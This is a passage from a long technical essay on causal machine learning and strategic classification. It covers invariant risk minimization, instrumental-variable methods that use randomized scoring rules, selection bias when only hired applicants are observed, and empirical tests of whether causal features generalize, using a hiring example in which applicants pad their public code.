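Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than non-invariant features. Otherwise, it relies on non-invariant features. An employer with 50 non-invariant features and 12 years of records, treating each year as an environment, would have far too few environments. For the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the training objective and looks almost the same as the invariant predictor on the training data. In environments that differ enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and it is almost always wrong when the non-invariant correlations reverse.

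Later papers report similar limits. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when the training environments are very alike, the penalty may not stop the method from using spurious features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the method to text and states that its success depends on spurious correlations varying between training environments. The researchers deliberately create this variation, but an employer won't have it if applicants have never had a reason to pad their code.

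An invariant feature also isn't necessarily a cause, as the supervised test in the hiring example showed. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the invariant features could be either causes or effects of the label.

### Values and inputs that the graph doesn't cover

A line fitted to data from people who practise up to twenty hours a week may be badly wrong at sixty, and knowing the right causal graph doesn't help. Skill might keep rising beyond the highest level of practice in the records, or it might level off, and both possibilities fit the records and the graph equally well. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves impossibility results of this sort and concludes that nonlinear models need strong assumptions to be reliable outside the range of the training data. Fitting a straight line avoids the problem only by assuming that the line continues.

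Text and images raise a different difficulty, because their raw parts aren't variables in any sensible causal graph. Kamath and colleagues point out that we can't expect a fixed set of pixels to have a stable relation to the label, although the hidden quantities behind the image might. Similarly, the word "Python" may be on a résumé because the applicant knows the language, because a friend told her to include it, or because she wrote that she has never used it. An employer can't classify the word itself as causal or non-causal, and first has to extract a variable such as "knows Python" from the text, then decide whether people can fake it. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that finding causes is much harder when the relevant variables are hidden, and that the methods for learning representations of them come with few guarantees.

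### The social-science question underneath

In 2023, Jessica Hullman's post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…* on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog reported a broader objection from a talk by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Lipton accepted that causal methods bring conceptual clarity to machine learning, but doubted that they solve its hard problems. He argued that they need assumptions nobody can justify when predictions rely on many variables and purely observational data. In Hullman's summary, each application still leaves a hard social-science problem to solve.

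Hullman illustrates this with discrimination in hiring. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers the same résumés under names that suggested different races. Some causal definitions of fairness go further and ask whether an employer would have treated a Black applicant the same if he had been white, after allowing for the effects of race on the rest of his life. The philosopher Lily Hu asks who this white counterpart would be. If the applicant, Jamal, has a grade average of 3.7, his counterpart could be someone with a 3.7 from the same school. The counterpart could also have a 3.9 from that school, to reflect the gap in grades between Black and white students there, or a 3.82 from another school that more white students attend. Whether Jamal faced discrimination can depend on which counterpart is chosen, and no dataset shows which one is right.

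The employer's question about code is narrower but has some of the same difficulty. "Publishing code" can mean fixing a serious bug alongside experienced engineers, which may well build skill, or correcting spelling mistakes in the documentation, which almost certainly doesn't. An arrow from code to skill has no definite strength until she decides which kind of work applicants would do more of, and that depends on the applicants and on the hiring rule.

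In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), Pearl argues that learning needs both data and "man-made models of how data are generated", since a table of conditional probabilities doesn't determine what an action will do. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that babies and chimpanzees learn about cause and effect without any formal theory. He added that observations that include the results of interventions are still data, and that what people think they know is sometimes wrong. Pearl replied, and Bengio accepted, that a baby starts with a rich inborn template for organising what it observes, and that causal models describe such a template, whether experts or data fill it in.

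Neither Pearl nor Lipton expects data alone to provide the assumptions, but how often people can provide good ones remains in dispute. This probably varies a lot between problems. Most employers could say with some confidence whether applicants can pad their code without learning anything. Nobody could draw a reliable graph of the thousand aspects of phone use in the Kenyan experiment. Even for the light tunnel, which researchers had built themselves, the data contradicted the published graph if the graph was taken to be complete.

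### Working with a range of answers

An employer who can't justify an exact assumption may still be able to justify a rough one. Partial identification means finding every value of a causal quantity that fits both the data and the stated assumptions. Sensitivity analysis means varying an assumption to see how wrong it would have to be before the conclusion changed.

In the example with hidden support, the slope of 1.5 combines the effect of practice with the effects of everything associated with it. How much is due to practice depends on the correlation between practice and all other influences on skill combined. If it is 0, the effect of practice is 1.5. If it is 0.5, the effect is 1, the true value in this example. Practice would have no effect only if the correlation were about 0.87. The employer can't measure this correlation, but she can compare it with the correlations between practice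 and the influences she does record. If earlier education has a correlation of 0.3 with practice, an overall correlation of 0.87 would be surprising, and she can be fairly confident that practice has some effect.

The same approach applies to public code. Suppose the employer has records from two years that differ only in how much people practised. They show that an extra unit of practice, together with the extra unit of code that comes with it, raises skill by 1, but not how much of this comes from writing the code. She assumes that each unit of code builds between 0 and 0.5 units of skill. She predicts skill as X + w(Z − X). The weights on X and Z add up to 1, so a general change in practice doesn't affect the prediction's error. The table shows the error for three values of w.

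| Weight on code, w | Before responses | 2 units added, code builds no skill | 2 units added, each builds 0.5 skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A weight of 0.25 has the lowest worst-case error. Ignoring code has the highest, because if writing code builds skill, a predictor without it misses the gain. Dropping a feature therefore also assumes something about the causal structure. But the employer's result depends on her range. If added code could also make people worse engineers by taking time from practice, she would need a wider range and a lower weight.

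Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyze the general problem for linear models with hidden confounders. Data from past environments identify the causal effects only along directions in which the features have already shifted, where a direction is a particular combination of changes. If future shifts stay within those directions, the decision-maker can find the best predictor without knowing all the effects. If they don't, the worst-case error of even the best predictor grows with the square of the shift's size, because the outcome may move by an unknown amount.

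They further assume only an upper limit on the overall size of the causal effects. The best predictor then gives new directions no weight when the shifts in them are large, and uses some of the information in them when the shifts are smaller. Zero is the safest guess here because a limit on size allows effects of either sign. The employer's weight was 0.25 because her range is entirely on one side of zero. On gene data, their method predicted better than existing ones as more of the test cases came from new kinds of shift.

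A limit on size is easier to defend than a complete graph, but it is still an assumption that the data can't confirm. The decision-maker will underestimate the worst case if the limit is too low, and the guarantee is weak if the limit is very high.

A few outcomes from people who have responded remove some of the uncertainty. The employer can then choose between candidate feature sets using the method described earlier, from the 2026 paper by Kostin and colleagues. They show that in linear models, large shifts make this choice easier because the candidates' errors move further apart. For example, if everyone adds 5 units of trivial code instead of 2, the error of the predictor with public code rises from 1.5 to 6.75, while the error with practice alone is 1. A handful of new cases would then be enough to distinguish the two predictors. When the candidates' errors are too close to tell apart,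 choosing the wrong one does less harm.

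## Learning causal effects from the way people respond

If an employer can't tell from her records whether publishing code builds skill, she can find out by changing what her predictor rewards. Suppose she tells a random half of the applicants that public code will count and the other half that it won't, and the first group publish 2 more units each. In the original hiring model, where code only reflects skill, the two groups are equally skilled on average, but in the reversed model, where people learn by publishing, the first group are more skilled by 4/3 on average.

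Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out learning causal effects from people's responses, because it concerns a designer who knows only people's costs and the distribution of the data. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out that a decision-maker who publishes one rule after another and observes the results is carrying out interventions.

### Three goals that can conflict

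In Shavit and colleagues' model, one action can change several features at once, including some that the decision-maker doesn't record. The outcome is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise, and these weights are the true causal coefficients. The decision-maker publishes her own weights for the features she records. People maximize their score minus *a*²/2 for each action of size *a*, so they set the size of each action equal to the number of points that one unit of it adds to their score. The decision-maker may want to raise outcomes, to predict them accurately after people respond, or to learn the true coefficients.

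Their example is a car insurer that records whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving make a customer safer, and each unit of either adds 1 to safety. Buying a car makes people drive 2 units more defensively, to protect their investment. Learning to ride a motorcycle gives them a licence but also a taste for thrills, which makes them drive 2 units less defensively.

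| Feature rewarded, with a weight of 1 | True coefficient | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 | −1 |

Rewarding the one visible cause makes drivers less safe, for the same reason that rewarding practice backfired when practice took time from mentoring. Minivan ownership is useless for the first and third goals but may help with prediction, since careful parents tend to drive minivans.

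To find the weights that raise average safety the most, the insurer first measures average safety without publishing a rule. It then rewards each feature alone for one round and records how much average safety changes. The best weights are these changes, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. (Without a limit on the weights, bigger rewards would always raise safety more.) In this example, the weights are about 0.89 for owning a car, 0 for a minivan and −0.45 for a licence, and they raise safety by 2.24. With *d* visible features, this takes *d* + 1 rounds, and the insurer doesn't need to know what the actions are or what it has failed to record.

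Prediction is harder. If people's responses are unrelated to their starting features, the total error is the error on people before they responded plus the error in forecasting how their responses change outcomes. The second error depends on the published weights in a complicated way. Shavit and colleagues have an efficient method only for cases where the ordinary predictor overestimates the benefit of people's responses.

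To learn the true coefficients, the decision-maker must see every feature that affects the outcome. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Publish no rule, and record how people's features vary.
2. Reward one feature at a time, and record how all the features move.
3. Calculate which rule would spread the features out most in the directions where they vary least.
4. Publish that rule, and run an ordinary regression on the people who respond to it.

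The number of rounds is again proportional to the number of features. The method helps when two features are strongly correlated. If applicants who practise more also take more courses, the employer can't tell from a regression which of the two builds skill, but a rule that rewards only courses makes them vary separately. If everybody responds by the same amount, though, the regression must also include people from another round, unless the employer already knows the intercept.

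Even when everything relevant is visible, the true coefficients don't generally produce the best outcomes. Shavit and colleagues write that these coefficients satisfy all three goals in that case, but their own formula shows otherwise for outcomes. If the insurer could record defensive driving, the true coefficients, scaled to the allowed size, would raise safety by about 3.5. The best rule of that size would raise it by 6.4, because it also accounts for how easily people can change each feature.

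### The published rule as an instrument

Seeing every relevant feature is a lot to ask. In the earlier example with unrecorded support U, regressing skill on practice gave a slope of 1.5 although the true effect was 1. Suppose the employer now scores applicants by θ times their practice and draws θ at random for each of them, with variance 1. If extra practice *a* costs *a*²/2, everyone adds θ units:

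- X := U + e + θ (practice)
- Y := X + U + n (skill)

Practice now has variance 3 and covariance 4 with skill, so ordinary regression gives 4/3. This is closer to 1 because part of the variation in practice is now unrelated to support, but more data won't bring the estimate any closer.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, use only the part of the variation that comes from the rule. Since θ is independent of U, e and n, its covariance with practice is Var(θ) = 1. Its covariance with skill is Cov(θ, X) + Cov(θ, U) + Cov(θ, n) = 1 + 0 + 0. Therefore

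Cov(θ, Y) / Cov(θ, X) = 1

which is the true effect. If practice were cheaper and everyone added 2θ units, both covariances would double and the ratio would stay the same, so the employer doesn't need to know people's costs.

Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) gives the three usual conditions. Here, the rule has to change practice, affect skill only through practice, and be independent of hidden confounders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a hospital that wants to know whether intensive care helps newborns. Severity affects both admission and health, and the hospital's data don't fully record it, so the instrument is how much further the family would have to travel to a specialist unit. When an instrument has two values, the estimate is the difference in outcomes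 divided by the difference in treatment. The comparison at the start of this section is an example, and in the reversed model it gives 4/3 ÷ 2 = 2/3, the true effect of a unit of code.

With several features, Harris and colleagues regress each feature on the published weights, regress the outcome on the same weights, and solve for the coefficients. Take the earlier case in which practice and publishing were complementary. One more unit of weight on practice raises practice by 1 and code by 1, while one more on code raises practice by 1 and code by 2. Skill rises by 1 either way. The coefficients must then satisfy

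β_X + β_Z = 1
β_X + 2β_Z = 1

so practice has an effect of 1 and code has none. The employer learns both that code doesn't build skill and that rewarding code would nevertheless make applicants more skilled.

Drawing θ at random guarantees the third condition but not the second. Suppose each unit of θ also leads applicants to get one more unit of mentoring, which the employer doesn't record and which builds skill as much as practice does. The ratio is then 2. Harris and colleagues show that no method can recover the coefficients when a hidden feature always moves with a visible one, because effects of 1 for practice and 1 for mentoring produce the same data as effects of 2 and 0. The employer would still be right to expect 2 units of skill for each unit of practice her rule induces, as long as people keep responding in the same way.

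### The admissions experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated university applicants, loosely based on a real dataset of 1,000 students. Applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds started with lower school grades and lower SAT scores, averaging 800 on the SAT compared with 1,000 for the others. They also needed more effort to raise their grades and scores, and did worse at university for reasons unrelated to either measure. In the simulation, each extra point of school grade average raised the university grade average by 0.5, and SAT scores had no effect.

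Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that every 100 SAT points added about 0.05 points to a student's university grade average, and this error didn't shrink over 5,000 applicants. The instrumental variable estimate approached the true values, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of applicants.

The simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this result was to be expected. It also varied the predictor's weights much more than a university could. The weight on school grades had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so better grades lowered the predicted outcome for about three applicants in ten. The weight on SAT scores had a standard deviation of 10, so better scores lowered the predicted outcome for nearly half.

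### Learning from retraining alone

A decision-maker may learn something about causes without planning an experiment, because retraining already changes the rule. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) give the example of a university that finds two good predictors of success, school grades and the make of car parents arrive in on visit day. If admissions reward the car, families rent expensive ones, and cars get less weight in the next regression. Rewarding grades leads students to study harder and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

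In Bechavod and colleagues' model, each person spends a budget on the single feature that raises her score most per unit spent, and the university periodically refits a regression to all the data so far. They prove that this recovers the true coefficients of features that enough people have changed, but it may learn nothing about the others. Suppose each person's three features are equal before she responds, and only the first affects the outcome. If people change only the first, the data determine that its coefficient is 1 and that the other two sum to zero, but 5 and −5 would fit as well as 0 and 0.

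Retraining can also get stuck on the wrong coefficients. In another example from the same paper, everyone starts at zero on two features with true coefficients of 1 and 2, and raising either feature takes the same effort. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone raises only that one, and the data contain no information about the second. A regression that breaks ties by choosing the smallest weights then gives the second feature a weight of 0, so nobody ever raises it, even though its true coefficient is twice as large.

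Bechavod and colleagues' remedy is to break ties the other way and put a large weight on some direction that people haven't yet explored. People will then have changed every feature after at most as many periods as there are features. Bechavod and colleagues prefer retraining to a deliberate experiment partly because a bank may not want to lend "blindly", ignoring most of what it knows about a customer in order to learn. But putting a large weight on a feature of unknown value is also an experiment, and a customer might find it as odd as blind lending.

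These results also assume no hidden confounder. If support is unrecorded, refitting the regression would still give the wrong slope. A university could instead use its past rules as instruments, as Harris and colleagues allow, but only if changes in the rule are unrelated to changes in who applies. Suppose a rule that rewards practice more heavily attracts better-supported applicants, so that average support rises by 0.2 for each unit of θ. The estimate is then 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17, instead of 1. Assigning rules at random after people have applied would avoid this bias, provided they still have time to respond.

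### Outcomes only for those accepted

So far we have assumed that the employer learns everyone's skill, including that of people she rejected. Real employers usually see only how the people they hire turn out. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* that the instrumental method fails in that case.

In the hiring example, suppose half the applicants face a weight of 1 on practice and the other half face a weight of 3, and the employer hires those with at least 2 units of practice.

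| Whose skill the employer sees | Practice, weight 1 | Practice, weight 3 | Skill, weight 1 | Skill, weight 3 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Those with practice of at least 2 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 0.16 |
| The top half under each weight | 2.13 | 4.13 | 2.69 | 4.69 | 1 |

With the fixed bar, practice seems to have almost no effect. When the weight is low, fewer people reach the bar, and the ones who reach it have more support on average, which makes up for most of their missing practice. The weight was independent of support among applicants, but not among the people hired.

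The last row shows Vo and colleagues' solution. If everyone responds by the same amount, a larger weight moves all the applicants up equally, and the top half still consists of the same kind of people. With several features, the employer must compare rules that differ only by a common factor, such as weights of 1 and 2 against weights of 2 and 4, since any other change would reorder the applicants. Each pair of rules gives one equation, so she needs several pairs, each with its weights in a different proportion. The method fails if better-supported applicants also respond more strongly, because the ranking then changes with the size of the weights.

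When several employers compete, a single employer can't solve this alone. Applicants respond to all the published rules together and accept at most one offer, so a change in one employer's rule alters who ends up at the others. Vo and colleagues prove that the method works again if all the employers scale their weights in the same rounds. In simulations with three colleges, two cooperated while the third kept its own schedule. When the third joined them, its estimates became much more accurate, and the other two colleges' estimates also improved.

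They want a regulator to organise this, because a college that cares only about its own students may not choose a rule that encourages applicants to improve. A rule both selects people and motivates them, and the best rule for one purpose can be poor for the other. The conflict was small in their simulation, where the college's students had an average grade of 2.53 under the rule that was best for the college and 2.51 under the causal coefficients.

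### What such experiments cost

Long delays make these methods much less useful. If a bank has 20 features and loans take two years to succeed or fail, testing the features one after another takes 21 rounds, or 42 years. Shavit and colleagues' procedure for raising outcomes can run all the rounds at once on separate groups, which cuts this to two years but leaves each group with a twenty-first of the customers. Their procedure for the coefficients needs outcomes only in its last round, since the earlier rounds only record how features change. Even so, they recommend these methods mainly for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and warn that predictions become substantially less accurate while the experiments last. The methods also assume that new people arrive each round, which isn't true if an applicant who practised hard under last year's rule applies again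 and still has the skill she gained.

If nobody can change a feature, θ has no covariance with it and the ratio is 0/0. But a decision-maker doesn't need to know the causal effect of something like age to predict how people will respond to her rule. Features that people can only change together are more of a problem, because no rule can separate their effects.

If only a tenth of applicants read the rule, both covariances in the hiring example fall to a tenth and their ratio is still 1, but the employer needs a hundred times as many applicants for the same precision. The estimate also describes only the people who respond. This doesn't matter if an extra unit of practice helps everyone equally, as the hiring model assumes. But if practice helps those who read the rule more than others, the employer will overestimate how much it would help the rest. Applicants may also lie. If they invent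 half of every reported increase in practice, the estimate is 0.5, which is correct for reported practice but too low for real practice.

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest that decision-makers choose an acceptable amount of variation. Less variation makes the estimate less precise. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, 200 applicants are enough to estimate the effect of practice to within about 0.1, but a standard deviation of 0.1 requires 20,000. Few employers have 20,000 applicants, and with a standard deviation of 1, two people who each have 3 units of practice can easily get scores 3 points apart by chance.

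The same paper argues that using the true coefficients is a matter of fairness. Suppose a rule gives a weight of 0.5 to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Two applicants are alike except that one can raise this feature by 2 units for each unit of effort and the other can't raise it at all. With one unit of effort, the first applicant scores a point more than the second, although neither is better qualified. The true coefficients prevent this because they give the feature no weight, but the employer has to use other rules for a while to learn those coefficients.

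A trial rule may also lead people to do things that make them worse off. In Shavit and colleagues' example, the insurer has to reward motorcycle licences for a round to discover that doing so makes drivers less safe, and the customers who respond will have more accidents.

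## Tests of causal features on real data

An employer who can't afford experiments could use existing data to check whether predictors restricted to causes predict better in a new place or group of people. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt ran this check on 16 prediction tasks and found that causal features alone never predicted better than all the features together. Nobody in their data was responding to the predictors, so the result doesn't show the employer whether causal features would help when people do respond.

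### Sixteen tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone has diabetes or voted in a presidential election. The researchers trained predictors in some environments and tested them in another. For example, they trained the voting predictors on data from outside the American South and tested them on data from the South.

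Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, official guidance and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. Their larger "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome may also affect. For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they live. High blood pressure is in neither set, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

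The table shows four of the tasks. Its last column gives the approximate range of accuracies in the new group across all the feature sets and a predictor that gives everyone the same prediction.

| Task | New group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy in new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |
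| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
| Hospital mortality | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |

For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They selected models using only data from the training environments.

In all 16 tasks, using every feature gave the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set came next and the causal set last. This ranking also held when the researchers gave both outcomes equal weight, though accuracy differences of a point or less, as for diabetes, would hardly matter to most decision-makers. Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the old environment to the new one with all features than with causal ones. The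 causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its predictors predicted the same outcome for nearly every patient.

Methods that look for causes automatically didn't help. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers could run it. Another algorithm selected high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes, and one run on a sample of 1,000 people selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

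Five tasks included features that are clearly effects of the outcome. Used alone, these features predicted very badly in the new environment in two of the tasks, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. Nastl and Hardt found this astounding, but the supervised test in the hiring model follows the same pattern and is safe to use only in combination with practice.

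### Were the features labelled correctly?

The theorem that causal predictors are stable assumes that they use all the causes, but the conservative sets leave out many. For income, they contain only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, because income may affect them too. The relation between age and income can differ between regions with different jobs, so this predictor's failure is little evidence against the theorem. It's also an odd way to prevent gaming, because people can't change these four features and so can't improve their score honestly either.

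The arguably causal sets probably contain more of the real causes, so they provide a fairer test. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation for a 2026 conference, reused Nastl and Hardt's feature sets and reported these accuracies in new environments, in percent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
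| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Training for the worst group | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Evening out errors between environments | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal set is the least accurate in every row, but the arguably causal set slightly outperforms the full feature set in three of the five. With boosted trees, the most accurate method, dropping the features that are not even arguably causal lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and dropping the doubtful causes as well lowers it by another 6.8. An employer who wants to guard against gaming may therefore lose little accuracy by excluding features that clearly aren't causes, but much more by excluding every feature she has doubts about.

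Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in labeling features as causal could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal sets one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Some subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

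A single mislabeled feature is therefore unlikely to explain the results. Several mislabeled features are harder to rule out, since the income task alone has about 8 million subsets of features, and no choice of subset can make up for causes that nobody recorded. These problems could explain the results without the theory being wrong, but they would also limit its use in practice, because an employer sorting her own features would face the same doubts and the same gaps in her records.

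A feature correctly labelled as a cause may still have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California.

### Why non-causal features can help in a new place

In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by acting as a proxy for the confounder.

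The earlier example with unrecorded support U, where practice is X := U + e and skill is Y := X + U + n, shows how this works. Suppose the employer also counts references, R := U + m. All the noises are independent and have variance 1. References don't make anyone a better engineer, but people with more support tend to have more of them. The best prediction of skill from X and R is (4X + R)/3.

| Situation | Practice, true causal slope of 1 | Practice, regression slope of 1.5 | Practice and references |
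|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| New region, 2 units more support on average | 6 | 2.5 | 1.78 |
| Original region, everyone adds 3 references | 2 | 1.5 | 2.33 |

In the new region, practice rises by 2 and skill by 4. The causal slope predicts only half of the gain in skill because it ignores the direct effect of support. References partly reveal the extra support, so the predictor that includes them has the lowest error in both regions and the smallest increase in error between them. But if applicants collect references from friends, that predictor does worse than either of the others.

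Several non-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's data look like stand-ins of this sort. For example, removing marital status or employer health insurance made predictions of income less accurate in the new environment, and removing opinions on abortion or gun control did the same for predictions of whether someone votes. The tasks test whether such features still help after a move to another place or group, as in the table's second row, but none of them tests the situation in the third row.

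Reddy and colleagues prove that when hidden confounding shifts, predicting well requires learning relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Invariant risk minimisation produces a similar error. Adding a proxy for the confounder improves predictions.

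### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

A test can show the advantage of causal features only if some of the other correlations break in the new environment. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives theoretical evidence that a benchmark is a reliable test when non-causal correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks lack such shifts. On these benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the old environment also tend to be most accurate in the new one, which we would not expect if they relied on correlations that had broken.

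Average accuracy can also hide the harm from relying on a correlation that sometimes fails. Suppose a correlation still holds for 80 of 100 new cases. A model that relies on it gets 95 percent of those right but only 50 percent of the other 20, for an overall accuracy of 86 percent. A model that ignores the correlation gets 80 percent right in both groups. The first model has the higher average, although it does far worse on the 20 cases where the correlation fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for such cases and found coherent subsets in which the models that were more accurate in the old environment were less accurate in the new one. Some of these subsets covered more than half of the test set. The search selected cases because they showed this pattern, so its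 results can't be used to estimate how often a decision-maker would meet them.

I don't think this reply justifies using causal features as a general method for moving a predictor to a new place. If ordinary differences between regions or schools rarely reverse a correlation, someone concerned only with those differences should use all the features. Nastl and Hardt reasonably conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to find real datasets where those techniques succeed.

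Gaming is different because the predictor itself gives people a reason to break the correlation. Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all features may work well because the new environment often contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case the best classifier stays the same. An applicant who pads her public code violates this condition, since she now has the record of a better engineer without the skill. In their simulations, causal features predicted better than all features only when the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the outcome. Padding public code also changes only an effect of the outcome.

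They also name two medical problems where causal modelling may be useful. In one, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the prediction would send them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate. In the other, predictors trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but stayed largely accurate when researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts.

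Comparisons on such problems are scarce. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, screened 1,761 articles on clinical prediction and related methods and included only 18. They note that developers rarely use causal methods and call for comparisons on simulated and real data.

### With a few cases from the new setting

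Nastl and Hardt's predictors had to work in the new environment without any outcomes from it. A decision-maker often has a few, and Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge adds to them. In their setup, this knowledge takes the form of a list of feature sets that might be invariant. Their procedure for linear predictors works as follows:

1. Fit a predictor to the old data for each feature set on the list.
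2. Fit another predictor to half of the new cases, and discard every candidate that differs too much from it. If none are left, use the new predictor.
3. Use the other half to compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard those far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

This can match the best of k candidates if the best one's error is lower than the others' by at least about log(k)/n, where n is the number of new cases. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases instead may require a gap of about √(log(k)/n). For 512 candidates and 100 new cases, these gaps are about 0.06 and 0.25. Even with unlimited old data, choosing the better of two candidates would still require a gap of about 1/n.

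In the hiring model with a secure test, suppose the employer has two candidates, one with public code and one without. The table shows how many new cases she needs if we ignore the constants in the theorem and divide log 2 by the gap.

| Units of code added | Error without code | Error with code | Gap | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 13 |
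| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.007 | 104 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.278 | 3 |

The real numbers would be larger, partly because the guarantee also requires a minimum number of cases that grows with the number of features. If the employer knew nothing about the causal graph and had to consider all 512 subsets of nine features, the last column would be nine times as large, because log 512 is nine times log 2. According to the guarantee, causal knowledge lets her avoid this increase, though Kostin and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid it without that knowledge.

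An analyst with plenty of new cases can fit a new predictor and doesn't need the old ones. A regression fitted to n new cases with d features has an excess error of roughly d/n, or about 0.01 for ten features and 1,000 cases. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the analyst has enough new outcomes to choose between candidate predictors but too few to fit a new one well.

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on the light tunnel, using three training environments and a new environment with a strong shift. The ordinary predictor trained on the old data had the highest error, and the one based on invariant causal prediction did better. Their procedure had a low error using few cases from the new environment. This reverses Nastl and Hardt's ranking, but here researchers produced the shift by intervening on an apparatus, and they chose a large one.

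Their test on gene activity shows how little causal knowledge may be available. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using data from experiments that suppressed particular genes. Invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set, probably because many unobserved genes act as hidden confounders. The researchers therefore had to start with all 512 subsets of the nine genes, so any gain in this test comes from choosing well between models, not from knowing causes.

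### The experiment that is missing

To test resistance to gaming, researchers need people who can gain from a prediction and know how it works. The Kenyan experiment met both conditions, but it compared ordinary rules with rules adjusted for the measured difficulty of changing each feature, and the outcomes couldn't change within a week. A more direct test would apply rules with and without gameable features to the same population, disclose them at random, and measure everyone's true outcome.

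An online programming course would be a suitable setting. The organisers could offer scholarships based on predicted skill, using practice exercises, short supervised tests and public code as features. At the end, every student would take a supervised exam, including those who didn't get a scholarship, which avoids the problem of seeing outcomes only for people who were accepted. Before the course starts, the researchers would write down which features they consider gameable and fit both rules to data from an earlier year. They would then assign students at random to one of four groups:

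| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Without gameable features | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the original hiring model's predicted errors if students who know the rule add 2 units of trivial code and the restricted rule uses only practice. The left column repeats Nastl and Hardt's comparison without a change of environment. The difference between the columns measures the effect of people's responses, which their data can't show.

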